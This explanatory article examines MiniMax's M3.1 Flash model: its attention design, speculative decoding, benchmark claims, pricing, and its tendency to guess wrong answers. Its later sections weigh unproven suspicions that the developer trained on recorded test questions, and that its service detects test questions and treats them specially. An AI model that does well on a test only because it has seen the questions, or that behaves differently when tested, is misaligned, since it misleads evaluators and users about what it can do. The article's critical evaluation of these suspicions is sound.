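The smaller cache saves memory and reading time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, vLLM expands the 4-bit keys and values to 8 bits before multiplying them. Rounding errors in the cache also persist, because every later token that selects a block reads the same rounded values. In the indexer, a rounding error can change which blocks the model reads. Both effects make it important to train attention with the rounding in place.

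MiniMax's launch post doesn't compare M3.1 Flash with and without the sparser attention or the 4-bit numbers, so it is unknown how much these changes hurt the model's performance, if at all. The model scores better than M3 on MiniMax's tests, so any damage was smaller than the gains from other training.

### Power-aware scheduling

*MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* (杨, 2026) reports that MiniMax also named "power-aware scheduling" among its efficiency measures. 凤凰网科技 reported that the company divides electrical power finely among its computing cards to keep them running at a high rate.

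A chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit. Prefill draws more power than decoding because it keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decoding spends much of its time waiting for memory. A scheduler could give more power to the chips that would otherwise slow down and less to those waiting for data. MiniMax hasn't publicly described its method, so this is a guess.

In its post on M4, MiniMax wrote that it had hit the "power wall" on several types of chip during training and inference. Power-aware scheduling is a feature of the servers, not the weights, so people who download M3.1 Flash have to build their own or do without it.

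### Speculative decoding

Ordinary decoding is slow because the chip must reread the active weights and the relevant part of the cache for every new token. Checking several proposed tokens is much faster than generating them one by one, because the model can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt.

M3.1 Flash comes with a small draft model, of a type called DSpark, that proposes the next few tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities for all of those positions in one pass, and the software checks the proposed tokens in order. It keeps a token if the large model's probability for it is at least as high as the draft model's. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. For example, if the draft model gives a token 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the software keeps it 80% of the time.

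At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had rated too low. If the large model rejects the fifth of seven proposals, the pass yields five tokens, four from the draft plus the replacement. If the large model accepts all seven, it adds an eighth. Under this rule, every possible text is as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so a poor draft model wastes time but doesn't lower quality.

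Mixture-of-experts models gain somewhat less from this method than other models do. Neighbouring tokens often go to different experts, so checking eight positions requires reading more weights than generating one token.

M3 could also use speculative decoding, but with a separately published draft model. vLLM's example for M3 set the draft model to propose three tokens at a time, which vLLM called a cautious starting point. For M3.1 Flash, vLLM sets the number to seven on NVIDIA chips and three on AMD chips.

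Proposing more tokens helps only if the main model accepts enough of them. *MiniMax M3 EAGLE3.1*, the page for another draft model made for M3, reports an average acceptance length of 2.80 tokens. The figure was 3.32 for programming and 2.01 for roleplay, presumably because code is more predictable than fiction. Acceptance length stayed almost the same as the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. DSpark may do better or worse, but it probably also helps most with programming.

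### What MiniMax has not disclosed

MiniMax's launch post for M3.1 Flash covers test scores, speed and price, but has no information about the training data, including its source, size or cutoff date.

Slightly more is known about M3. MiniMax wrote that rebuilding its data pipeline had made it possible to scale training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens. NVIDIA restated this as M3 having trained on about 100 trillion tokens, but MiniMax was describing how much data the pipeline can supply and didn't quite say how much M3 used.

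MiniMax hasn't said whether it trained M3.1 Flash from scratch or started from M3's trained weights. Reusing the weights seems much more likely. The two models have the same total and active parameter counts and were released less than five months apart. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF* also carries M3's architecture label, "minimax_m3_vl". MiniMax's own experiment showed that a model can switch from full attention to MSA late in training, and M3 had only three full-attention layers left to switch.

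But two models can share a design and a label without sharing any weights. NVIDIA's documentation, for example, describes M3's language network as derived from M2.7. "Derived" probably refers to the design, because M3 is nearly twice the size of M2.7 and, according to MiniMax, was trained on images and video as well as text from the first step.

Outsiders could test whether M3.1 Flash was trained starting from M3's weights, since both models' weights are public. If it was, its weights would still closely resemble M3's, even after rounding to 4 bits, whereas the weights of two models trained separately from random starting values don't match number by number.

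## How well does it do on tests of coding, office work and computer use?

By MiniMax's own figures, M3.1 Flash roughly matches the best American models of September 2026 at coding, beats them at office workflows, and is the best Chinese model at operating a computer. In independent tests, it scores much higher than M3 but well below the leading models.

### MiniMax's results

MiniMax's launch post reports scores on six tests. The table below shows all of them except the cybersecurity test CyberGym. The comparison scores, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also come from MiniMax's launch material. They are reported in *大肥鱼遇劲敌*, a launch-week article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, and in *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax*, from the French developer site Developpez.com.

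| Test | Kind of work | M3.1 Flash | Comparison, according to MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation-Bench v1.0.6 | office workflows across several apps | 62.2 | Claude Opus 5: 50.3; GPT-5.6 Sol: 45.8 |
| BankerToolBench | banking | 76.2 | tied with Claude Opus 5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 73.7% | Claude Opus 5: 74.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.0% |
| OSWorld V2 | operating a computer | 61.7 | first among Chinese models |
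| Agents' Last Exam | professional work on a computer | 29.6 | first among Chinese models |

**Automation-Bench** comes from Zapier, a company that connects business programs. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and HR, in simulated copies of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A typical task might be to find overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, message the responsible salespeople and record each case in the customer database. The model has to work out which requests to send to which app.

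Artificial Analysis runs its own version of this test, called AutomationBench-AA, and publishes the marking rules. After the model finishes, a program inspects the apps to check whether the model met its objectives and kept to its guardrails, which are conditions that were true at the start and had to stay true. A model that breaks a guardrail, for instance by sending a reminder to a customer who has already paid, scores zero for the task. Otherwise the score is the percentage of objectives completed, so a model that completed three of four objectives on every task would score 75 without fully completing any task.

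The score of 62.2 probably comes from MiniMax's own run rather than Artificial Analysis's, because 雷峰网 describes a set of 600 tasks and Artificial Analysis uses 657 private ones. The source isn't clear, though, since MiniMax's post calls the test AutomationBench-AA in one place and Automation-Bench in another.

**BankerToolBench** tests financial work that, according to MiniMax, requires planning over many steps, keeping figures consistent across documents, following compliance rules and using several tools in sequence. MiniMax's post doesn't specify whether the score of 76.2 is the share of tasks done correctly or an average of partial marks, and the two can differ greatly. For example, GDP.pdf, another test of office work, has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would earn an average mark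 of 90% but meet all 13 criteria on only about a quarter of tasks (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25).

**DeepSWE** tests whether a model can navigate existing code, add a feature or fix a fault, and test its own work. MiniMax wrote that M3.1 Flash's score places it "alongside top models", which is fair, since M3.1 Flash, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of each other. On a test with 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 74% is about 4 points, so differences this small can't show which of the three is best. DeepSeek reported a score of 77.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. Riley noted at launch that nobody had independently checked either company's result.

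**OSWorld V2** measures how well a model uses a computer and carries a task from one application to another. In the original OSWorld, the model sees screenshots of a desktop and controls the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the resulting files or settings.

**Agents' Last Exam** uses tasks from real professional work. M3.1 Flash scored 29.6, the lowest of the five, and so missed most of the available marks. This may still be the best score of any Chinese model in October, as MiniMax says, but it is a poor reason to let the model do such work unsupervised.

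### Which models MiniMax compared it with

Opus 5.5 had already succeeded Anthropic's Opus 5 when M3.1 Flash launched on 19 October. ifanr's *和 Opus 5.5 同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1 让 Flash 开始超纲了* (2026) had compared Opus 5.5 with a preview of M3.1 Flash on 2 October. But as recently as September, Artificial Analysis had chosen Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges for two of its tests because they were current models. By November the firm was also using GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's next generation of models.

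M3.1 Flash ranked first on Automation-Bench only among the models in MiniMax's comparison. The description in the post, "among the top performers", is more cautious than those in some of the headlines.

The launch-week evidence comparing M3.1 Flash with Opus 5.5 is anecdotal. 雷峰网 reported that a developer named Hassan asked both models for a web page to launch a hardware product. He was happy with M3.1 Flash's design, and the model finished about four times faster than Opus 5.5. 雷峰网 cautioned that one developer's trial can't show how well a model performs in general.

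### How test conditions change a score

A model's score on an agent test also depends on the software around the model, the settings and the scoring rules. The text of MiniMax's launch post doesn't give these for any of the five results.

The software that runs the model during a test, called a harness, determines how much of its earlier work the model sees and when it must stop. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis uses a simple harness that always shows the model its full history and allows 500 steps. Other harnesses summarise long histories, which saves space but can lose details needed later. AutomationBench-AA allows 50 turns, so a model that works in many small steps can run out of turns on a task it would otherwise have finished.

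In its own trial, 雷峰网 gave M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a hand-drawn campus plan and a table of building sizes, and asked each to build a 3D campus that a visitor could explore in a web browser. Both met the main requirements, but M3.1 Flash took 55.4 minutes and DeepSeek's model took about 121. However, M3.1 Flash ran in MiniMax Code, its maker's own program, while DeepSeek's model ran in OpenCode, and each did the task only once. It's therefore unclear how much of the difference of about 65 minutes came from the models.

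Scores also depend on the effort level, which for M3.1 Flash runs from Low to Max. At higher levels a model usually reasons for longer before it acts, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake. Artificial Analysis prints the level next to many models' names, as in "Claude Haiku 5.5 (max)", because comparing one model at its highest setting with another at a middle one partly compares the settings.

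Repeated attempts can change a result even more. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a test, and that its attempts are independent:

- If the tester counts the first attempt, or averages several, the expected score is 60%.
- If the tester gives the model three attempts and counts the best, it is 93.6%.
- If the model has to succeed five times out of five, it is 7.8%.

Real differences are usually smaller, because a model tends to solve some tasks every time and others never. Artificial Analysis mostly uses the first method. It runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and averages the results, but runs each AutomationBench-AA task only once.

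Two companies can also run and mark the same test differently. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, gives models the original PDF files and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the answers. Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text, plus page images if they accept them, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to mark the answers. The tasks are identical, but Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores with Surge AI's.

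These conditions matter most for M3.1 Flash on Automation-Bench, where it leads Opus 5 by 12 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the lead, since the standard error with 600 tasks is about 2 points at most, but a better-suited harness or a higher effort level could account for part of it.

### The Intelligence Index in October

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on models, using the same prompts and rules for each. On 20 October, the day after the launch, M3.1 Flash scored 43 on the firm's Intelligence Index and M3 scored 29, according to 雷峰网. Some reports put M3.1 Flash's score at 42.

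The index was then at version 4.3.2. Tests of office work made up 40% of it:

- AA-Briefcase (15%) gives the model tasks from business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts.
- GDPval-AA (10%) asks for finished files, such as reports or spreadsheets, from 44 occupations.
- GDP.pdf (10%) asks questions about long professional documents.
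- AutomationBench-AA made up the other 5%.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each contributed 10%. The remaining 40% came from expert questions, research physics, reasoning over long documents and AA-Omniscience, which measures knowledge and how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

AutomationBench-AA, where MiniMax had its best result, has a small weight in the index. A score of 62.2 there would add 3.1 points to the index, of which the 12-point lead over Opus 5 would account for only 0.6. Most of M3.1 Flash's 14-point gain over M3 must therefore have come from other tests.

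AA-Briefcase counts for three times as much, and its marking is less direct. AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check each submission against a list of requirements. They also compare pairs of submissions for the quality of the analysis and the presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, a type of score used in chess, and converts it into index points:

$$\text{index points} = 15 \times \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

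A rating of 1,500 gives 7.5 points, and an extra 100 Elo adds 0.75. The result always stays between 0 and 15. Elo ratings can change when new competitors arrive, so the firm freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model.

### Why M3 has four different scores

M3 has had at least four scores on the Intelligence Index since June, although MiniMax hasn't announced any change to its weights. The differences come from changes to the index. This table combines the scores with the dates in Artificial Analysis's version history:

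| Index version | In use (2026) | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 55 | not yet released |
| 4.1 | June to August | 44 | not yet released |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | 29 | 43 |
| 5.0.1 | November | 19 | 29 |

In October, M3.1 Flash scored 43 on the index, 14 points ahead of M3 on the same version. M3's older score of 44 came from a different version, so comparing it with 43 would wrongly suggest that the new model is slightly worse. A score of 29 is also easy to misread, because it was M3's score in October and M3.1 Flash's in November.

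M3's scores fell largely because Artificial Analysis replaced tests on which it did well. The firm's launch review of M3 in June gave these results:

| Test | M3's score in June | What happened to the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 93% | removed in September |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 83% | removed in June |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74% | removed in October |
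| SciCode (scientific programming) | 45% | removed in October |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37% | replaced in October by a revised set of 1,000 questions |
| CritPt (research physics) | 4% | replaced in October by harder problems from its second version |

Tests become less useful once most good models do well on them. For the new version of CritPt, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. M3 does especially badly on the replacement tests. Terminal-Bench and its scientific version now make up a quarter of the index, and M3 gets less than half a point out of a possible 25 from them.

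For this reason, Raschka keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separate in *AA Intelligence Index*. He also warns that you can't tell why two models score differently from their scores alone, so the 14-point gain over M3 doesn't show that the changes to the model's design helped.

### What later tests support

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 of the index at the end of October, and it was a useful second test because so much of it was new. One addition, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks, each a change to a real open-source program. Cognition made it with people who maintain such programs, and designed the marking to show whether they would accept the change. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Cognition released the test on 27 October, four days after MiniMax published M3.1 Flash's weights.

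In November, M3.1 Flash scored 29 on version 5.0.1 and M3 scored 19, according to Artificial Analysis's MiniMax page. The lead was smaller in points than in October, but M3.1 Flash's score was again about one and a half times M3's. MiniMax's claim of a large improvement over M3 has therefore held up on two quite different sets of tests, which is better evidence than any one of the company's own scores.

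The claim that M3.1 Flash reaches "the level of leading models" has much less support. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at its highest effort setting, both scored 36 in November, 7 points more than M3.1 Flash, even though Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. M3.1 Flash was also 18 points behind MiniMax's M4, although M4's score comes from version 5.0.2, which differs slightly. It did better against other open-weight models, scoring 3 points more than Mistral Large 4, which had 26 in Raschka's snapshot of 2 November.

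Artificial Analysis's page for M3 later gave a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. M3.1 Flash is above that median and M3 is below it. In October, M3 had scored 29, well above the median of 19. The median rose even though the tests had become harder, so the group of models must have changed. By 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka matched to Artificial Analysis pages had a score on the new version. If the firm retested newer models first, the models left in the comparison would be a stronger group.

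M3.1 Flash could still beat Opus 5 at office workflows despite its lower overall score, since AutomationBench-AA makes up only 5% of the index. The index uses coding tests other than DeepSWE, so the model's DeepSWE score needs a separate check. Better results on those other tests would support the claim that M3.1 Flash is good at programming, but not that it equals Opus 5 on DeepSWE.

MiniMax's claims about computer use have the least outside support. The index doesn't include OSWorld V2 or Agents' Last Exam, and none of its nine tests requires a model to operate a graphical desktop. Models instead answer questions or work through a command line, code or direct requests to apps. A model can do all of this well and still operate a desktop poorly, so the index can't be used to confirm that M3.1 Flash is the best Chinese model at using a computer.

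## Did it memorise test questions, and does it admit what it does not know?

M3.1 Flash rarely admits that it doesn't know something. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it answered 56.2% of the questions correctly, more than three times M3's share, but gave wrong answers to nearly all the others. The size of the improvement made some Chinese testers suspect that the model's training data contained test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. Nobody has proved this, and the evidence so far is thin.

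### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software and engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The model must answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

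A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, while partly correct answers and refusals count for nothing. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct, *i* wrong and *a* not attempted, the two main results are:

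$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 92.8% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 92.8% of those questions, not that 92.8% of all its answers are false.

Under these rules, a guess with a probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, because most of them gave more wrong answers than right ones.

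### 56 right and 41 wrong

钛媒体 reported the accuracy and hallucination rates of M3 and M3.1 Flash, and the gap between M3.1 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other figures in this table follow from those.

| Per 100 questions | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.7 | 56.2 | 54.6 |
| Wrong | 15.3 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
| Declined or partly right | 68.0 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
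| Right minus wrong (net score) | 1.4 | 15.6 | 29.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 18.4% | 92.8% | 55.2% |

Per 100 questions, M3 got about 17 right and 15 wrong, and M3.1 Flash got about 56 right and 41 wrong. The new model almost stopped declining to answer, which added about 25 wrong answers. But it also got about 40 more right, so its net score rose by 14 points.

M3.1 Flash's answers are also slightly more reliable than M3's. About 42% of M3.1 Flash's full answers were wrong, compared with 48% of M3's. But M3 usually didn't answer, so the same 100 questions would produce 15 false answers from M3 and 41 from M3.1 Flash.

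Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost two points instead of one, M3 would score about −14 and M3.1 Flash about −25. The two would score the same with a penalty of about 1.6 points. M3.1 Flash is clearly the better choice for a pub quiz, but for recalling drug doses, M3's refusals would be more valuable than M3.1 Flash's extra right answers.

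M3's caution was unusual for MiniMax. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested M2.5 in February, it got 25% of questions right and had a net score of −41, which implies 66 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 88%. M3.1 Flash has gone back to guessing about as often as M2.5 did, but it is right much more often.

### How the leading models do

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, and added new ones. The October figures for M3.1 Flash appear to come from the older version, so they aren't strictly comparable with the scores below. Most models score lower on the new version, so the comparison probably favours M3.1 Flash.

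Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon answers roughly as many questions correctly as M3.1 Flash but gives about an eighth as many false answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Command A+ has a rate of 14%.

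Some very good models guess a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, gets 68% of questions right and has a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable's guessing produces fewer wrong answers than a weaker model's would at the same rate, because Fable has fewer questions left to get wrong. M3.1 Flash's hallucination rate is still well above Fable's.

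### The jump in accuracy

A tester who posts as Binkg was among those who raised the suspicion of contamination, citing in part the rise from 16.7% to 56.2% in about four and a half months. Over a similar period, Moonshot AI's models improved much less on the same test, from 47.6% for Kimi K3 to 51.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Two other comparisons make the jump look unusual. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models tend to recall more facts, but M3.1 Flash is the same size as M3. And 56% was once the highest accuracy on an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

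Some of the jump must come from the change in guessing. Artificial Analysis noted in its launch review that M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions in June, and it would surely have got some of the others right. But guessing can hardly explain all of the jump. To reach 56.2%, M3 would have had to get about 40 of the 68 questions it declined or only partly answered right (58%), yet it was right on only 52% of those it chose to answer. M3.1 Flash has almost certainly learned many answers that M3 didn't have, either through better training on facts in general or through contamination.

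Memorising the public questions can't explain the 39.5-point rise either. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the original questions, to keep developers from training on the rest. If M3.1 Flash had memorised every public question and otherwise known no more than M3, its accuracy would have risen by about 8 points, to 25%. Contamination could explain most of the rise only if the model had trained on private questions.

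Binkg suspects that MiniMax got the test questions when Artificial Analysis tested M3 in June, recognised what they were and used them in later training. Artificial Analysis ran those tests through an online service, before the weights were available. If the requests went through MiniMax's servers, the company could have recorded the questions.

This is possible, but the evidence only suggests that MiniMax had the opportunity. The launch review listed four companies selling access to M3, including MiniMax, and didn't specify which one's service handled the test. If it was MiniMax's, the company would have received the questions without the answers, though it could probably have found many of the answers because the questions come from published sources. Every company that runs the service on which its models are tested has the same opportunity. 钛媒体 pointed out that no request logs or training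 records have come out to support the accusation. Its article quotes no response from MiniMax or Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis publishes one check for contamination. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, which is good evidence that models in general weren't gaining from published questions. But the check can't detect the kind of contamination that Binkg suspects, because a company that had recorded the whole test from its own traffic would have both the public and the private questions, and its model would do equally well on each.

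### Old questions and new ones

A second accusation concerns 致知, a private ranking run by a well-known Chinese tester who goes by 猫老板 ("Boss Cat"). It covers logic, mathematics and code, with tasks such as tracing a fault through server logs, finding a route on a map under constraints, and working out the rules of a game without instructions. 猫老板 changes the questions every month but keeps some old ones to track progress.

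M3.1 Flash reportedly scored close to full marks on the old questions and close to zero on the new ones. A model gets three attempts at each question and the best one counts, so a score near zero means it failed almost every new question three times. Contamination would produce this pattern, since the old questions had gone through online services in earlier months.

Harder new questions would also produce this drop. Test maintainers have good reason to add questions that current models fail, because a question every model can answer doesn't help rank them. Separating the two explanations would require other models' scores on the same old and new questions. If those scores also dropped sharply, the new questions were harder. 钛媒体's account doesn't include those scores or the number of questions in each group.

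The marking rules also make simple memorisation a less likely explanation for the model's score, because a correct answer earns nothing on this test unless the reasoning behind it is valid. A model that had memorised only the final answers would still have to produce valid reasoning for each one, although it could have memorised that too if it was trained on full solutions.

猫老板 also noticed that M3.1 Flash averaged more than 40,000 tokens per question but solved some hard ones with about 10,000. This could mean that those questions were in its training data. However, models often reason longest on problems they can't solve, so many failures would raise the average and make the solved questions look short by comparison, even if they weren't in the training data.

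### One altered question

Binkg also experimented with a public AA-Omniscience question. It asks which long-range method in production planning forecasts needs such as the number, location and size of new plants, and the answer is resource requirements planning (RRP). Binkg changed "long-range" to "medium-range" and replaced the new plants with the labour, equipment and capacity needed to carry out the master production schedule, a company's plan of what to make and when. This changes the answer to rough-cut capacity planning (RCCP).

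DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Gemini 4 Argon both answered RCCP. M3.1 Flash answered RRP, as if the question hadn't changed.

钛媒体 repeated the experiment with M3.1 Flash, the same DeepSeek model and the fast mode of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. In English, M3.1 Flash again answered RRP, while the other two got it right. When the journalists translated the altered question into Chinese and asked it in new conversations, all three models answered correctly.

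The Chinese result shows that M3.1 Flash can distinguish between the two methods. It is also fairly consistent with memorisation. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, so a model that had memorised the English question might produce the old answer when given similar English wording, but not when asked in Chinese.

But RRP is also the most natural mistake. The two methods are neighbouring steps in the same planning system and have similar names in English, so a model could confuse them without having seen the test. Models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and 钛媒体 reported only one answer per model in each language. M3.1 Flash gets about 41% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, so one more wrong answer isn't surprising.

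Even if M3.1 Flash memorised this question, that wouldn't show that MiniMax had collected private ones. Artificial Analysis had published the question for download, so a developer that gathers text from the web could easily pick it up by accident.

### The Plotly and Mila test

M3.1 Flash did very well on another test where recalling facts is little use. Researchers from Plotly, which makes software for charts and data apps, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, gave models a simulated data warehouse with 20 million rows of wind-power records. The models had to answer business questions by querying the data and doing calculations. M3.1 Flash passed 41 of the 43 tasks, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

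Some questions were traps that couldn't be answered from the data. One asked how much solar power was generated, although the warehouse only had data on wind. A model that always made up an answer would fail these questions. Since M3.1 Flash failed only two tasks overall, it probably recognised most of the traps.

The wind-power result is consistent with the 92.8% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because the model could search the warehouse and find no solar data there. On AA-Omniscience, it had only its memory. M3.1 Flash should therefore be much safer for factual work with the relevant documents or a search tool than without them, though it may not use the tool when it is confident in a wrong answer.

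The result is weaker evidence against contamination than it first appears, because Space Bunny, the early version of M3.1 Flash, had already taken the test in September. If MiniMax trains on test questions sent to its service, M3.1 Flash may have been trained on these. Space Bunny passed 38 tasks and found two of the five patterns that the researchers had hidden in the data, while M3.1 Flash found all five. But the median time per question also rose, from 36 seconds for Space Bunny to 3 minutes for M3.1 Flash, which looks more like a longer investigation than a remembered answer.

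M3.1 Flash also kept a clear lead over M3 when Artificial Analysis replaced much of its Intelligence Index with newer tests at the end of October, which would be surprising if the model could only do well on questions it had seen. AA-Omniscience contributes little to that lead because the new model's guessing cancels out nearly all of its gain in accuracy. The current index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, so the October results would be worth 6.0 points to M3.1 Flash and 5.8 to M3.

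### How the open weights could settle it

Researchers can download the model and repeat the tests on their own machines, without sending questions through MiniMax's service, according to a 钛媒体 article reprinted on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. The published files don't include the training data, but a good experiment could still show whether the model had seen the test questions.

The most useful test would compare the model's scores on old and new questions. The downloaded weights haven't changed since their release, so the model can't have trained on questions written later. Artificial Analysis could take 500 of the private questions it used in June and write 500 more by the same method. The new questions should ask about facts that were public well before M3.1 Flash was trained, or the model might fail them only because the facts were too recent.

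Several other models would need to answer both sets, in case the new questions were harder. If the other models' accuracy fell by 3 points on the new questions and M3.1 Flash's fell by 30, chance couldn't explain the difference, because with 500 questions in each set the standard error of each drop would be about 3 points. If M3.1 Flash's accuracy fell by about as much as the others', its 56.2% would reflect real knowledge.

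Artificial Analysis may already have enough data for a first attempt. Version 1.1 mixes questions from the old test with new ones that weren't in the test in June. The firm could compare M3.1 Flash's accuracy on the two groups and check whether the gap is larger than for other models.

Outsiders don't have the private questions, but they could do several things with the public ones:

- **Compare the download with the service.** Some users of the Chinese forum Linux.do suspected that MiniMax detects test questions and treats them specially. If its online service does this, the downloaded model should score lower on the same questions.
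- **Repeat Binkg's experiment on a few hundred questions.** Each would have an original, a reworded, an altered and a translated version. The important number is how often M3.1 Flash gives the original answer to an altered question, compared with other models.
- **Measure how predictable the wording is.** With the weights, researchers can calculate the probability that a model assigns to every word of a question. If M3.1 Flash gives the exact wording a much higher probability than M3 does, but shows no such difference for reworded versions, it has probably seen the original text.

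Artificial Analysis removed all 600 of the earlier public questions from version 1.1 of the test, so each public question in the new version must be either newly written or formerly private. If the firm revealed which were which, outsiders could check whether M3.1 Flash had memorised private questions.

Even a clear sign of memorisation would not show how the questions got into the training data. Accidental copying from the web would be a reasonable explanation for the original public questions. It would be much harder to explain how the model had learned hundreds of questions that Artificial Analysis had never published.

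## What does it cost, and how fast is MiniMax's own service?

On MiniMax's own service, M3.1 Flash costs about half as much per token as M3. For cached input, which is text the service processed in an earlier request, it costs about a quarter as much. MiniMax's claim that agent tasks cost 70% less is nearly right for long jobs that reuse most of their input, but too high for other work. Artificial Analysis measured savings of 57% in October and 62% in November. The company's claim that the service is nearly three times faster has less support.

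### The price list

MiniMax charges in yuan in China and in dollars elsewhere. These are the prices per million tokens:

| | M3.1 Flash, any length | M3, up to 512,000 input tokens | M3, above 512,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.15 (1 yuan) | $0.30 (2.1 yuan) | $0.60 (4.2 yuan) |
| Cached input | $0.015 (0.1 yuan) | $0.06 (0.42 yuan) | $0.12 (0.84 yuan) |
| Output | $0.60 (4 yuan) | $1.20 (8.4 yuan) | $2.40 (16.8 yuan) |

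The yuan prices come from 财新网. The dollar prices for M3 come from *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026), a November guide by Puter, a company that sells access to many models through its software library. The price cut is slightly larger in yuan because M3's yuan and dollar prices correspond to a rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, and M3.1 Flash's to about 6.7.

M3's limit of 512,000 tokens applies to each request, not to a whole job. If the higher rate covers the entire request, as 财新网's description implies, a prompt of 500,000 new tokens costs 1.05 yuan on M3 and one of 600,000 costs 2.52 yuan. M3.1 Flash has no higher rate for long prompts, so the same prompts cost 0.50 and 0.60 yuan.

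When M3 came out in June, its price of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output was a one-week special offer, and the full price was $0.60 and $2.40, VentureBeat reported. In November, MiniMax's price page still showed the full price with a "Permanent 50% off", according to Puter. M3.1 Flash is 75% cheaper than M3's full price for both input and output, but hardly anyone was paying that price. M3.1 Flash's price carries no discount label.

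M3 customers can also pay MiniMax 1.5 times the standard rate for priority, which gives faster and more reliable responses. Puter found no priority rate for M3.1 Flash.

People who use the model through a coding tool can instead buy M Plan, a monthly subscription with a fixed quota. The quota has five-hour and weekly limits, and unused quota expires. MiniMax recommends M Plan for individual developers and per-token billing for companies that build the model into a product.

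### Do agent tasks cost 70% less?

Some launch coverage, including the headline of the promotional text in 财经网, misreported MiniMax's claim as a 70% price cut. Only the price of cached input fell that far. The text itself correctly gives cuts of more than 50% for new input and output and more than 70% for cached input. MiniMax's claim is about the total cost of agent tasks, which depends on how much of their input is cached.

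Each call in an agent task repeats the record of the earlier ones, and the service charges less for that part because it still has the keys and values from last time. Suppose that a job has *n* calls and each adds *a* tokens to the record. The service sees every token as new once and as cached in all later calls, so the share of input that is new is

$$\frac{na}{a+2a+\dots+na}=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 10 calls, about 18% of the input is new, and with 39 calls it is 5%. If each of the 39 calls adds about 12,800 tokens, the job uses 10 million input tokens in total, of which 9.5 million are cached. The last call has about 500,000 tokens, so the job just stays within M3's lower price band. With 100,000 output tokens, it costs this much in yuan:

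| | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 new input tokens | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 9.5 million cached input tokens | 3.99 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 output tokens | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Total | 5.88 | 1.85 |

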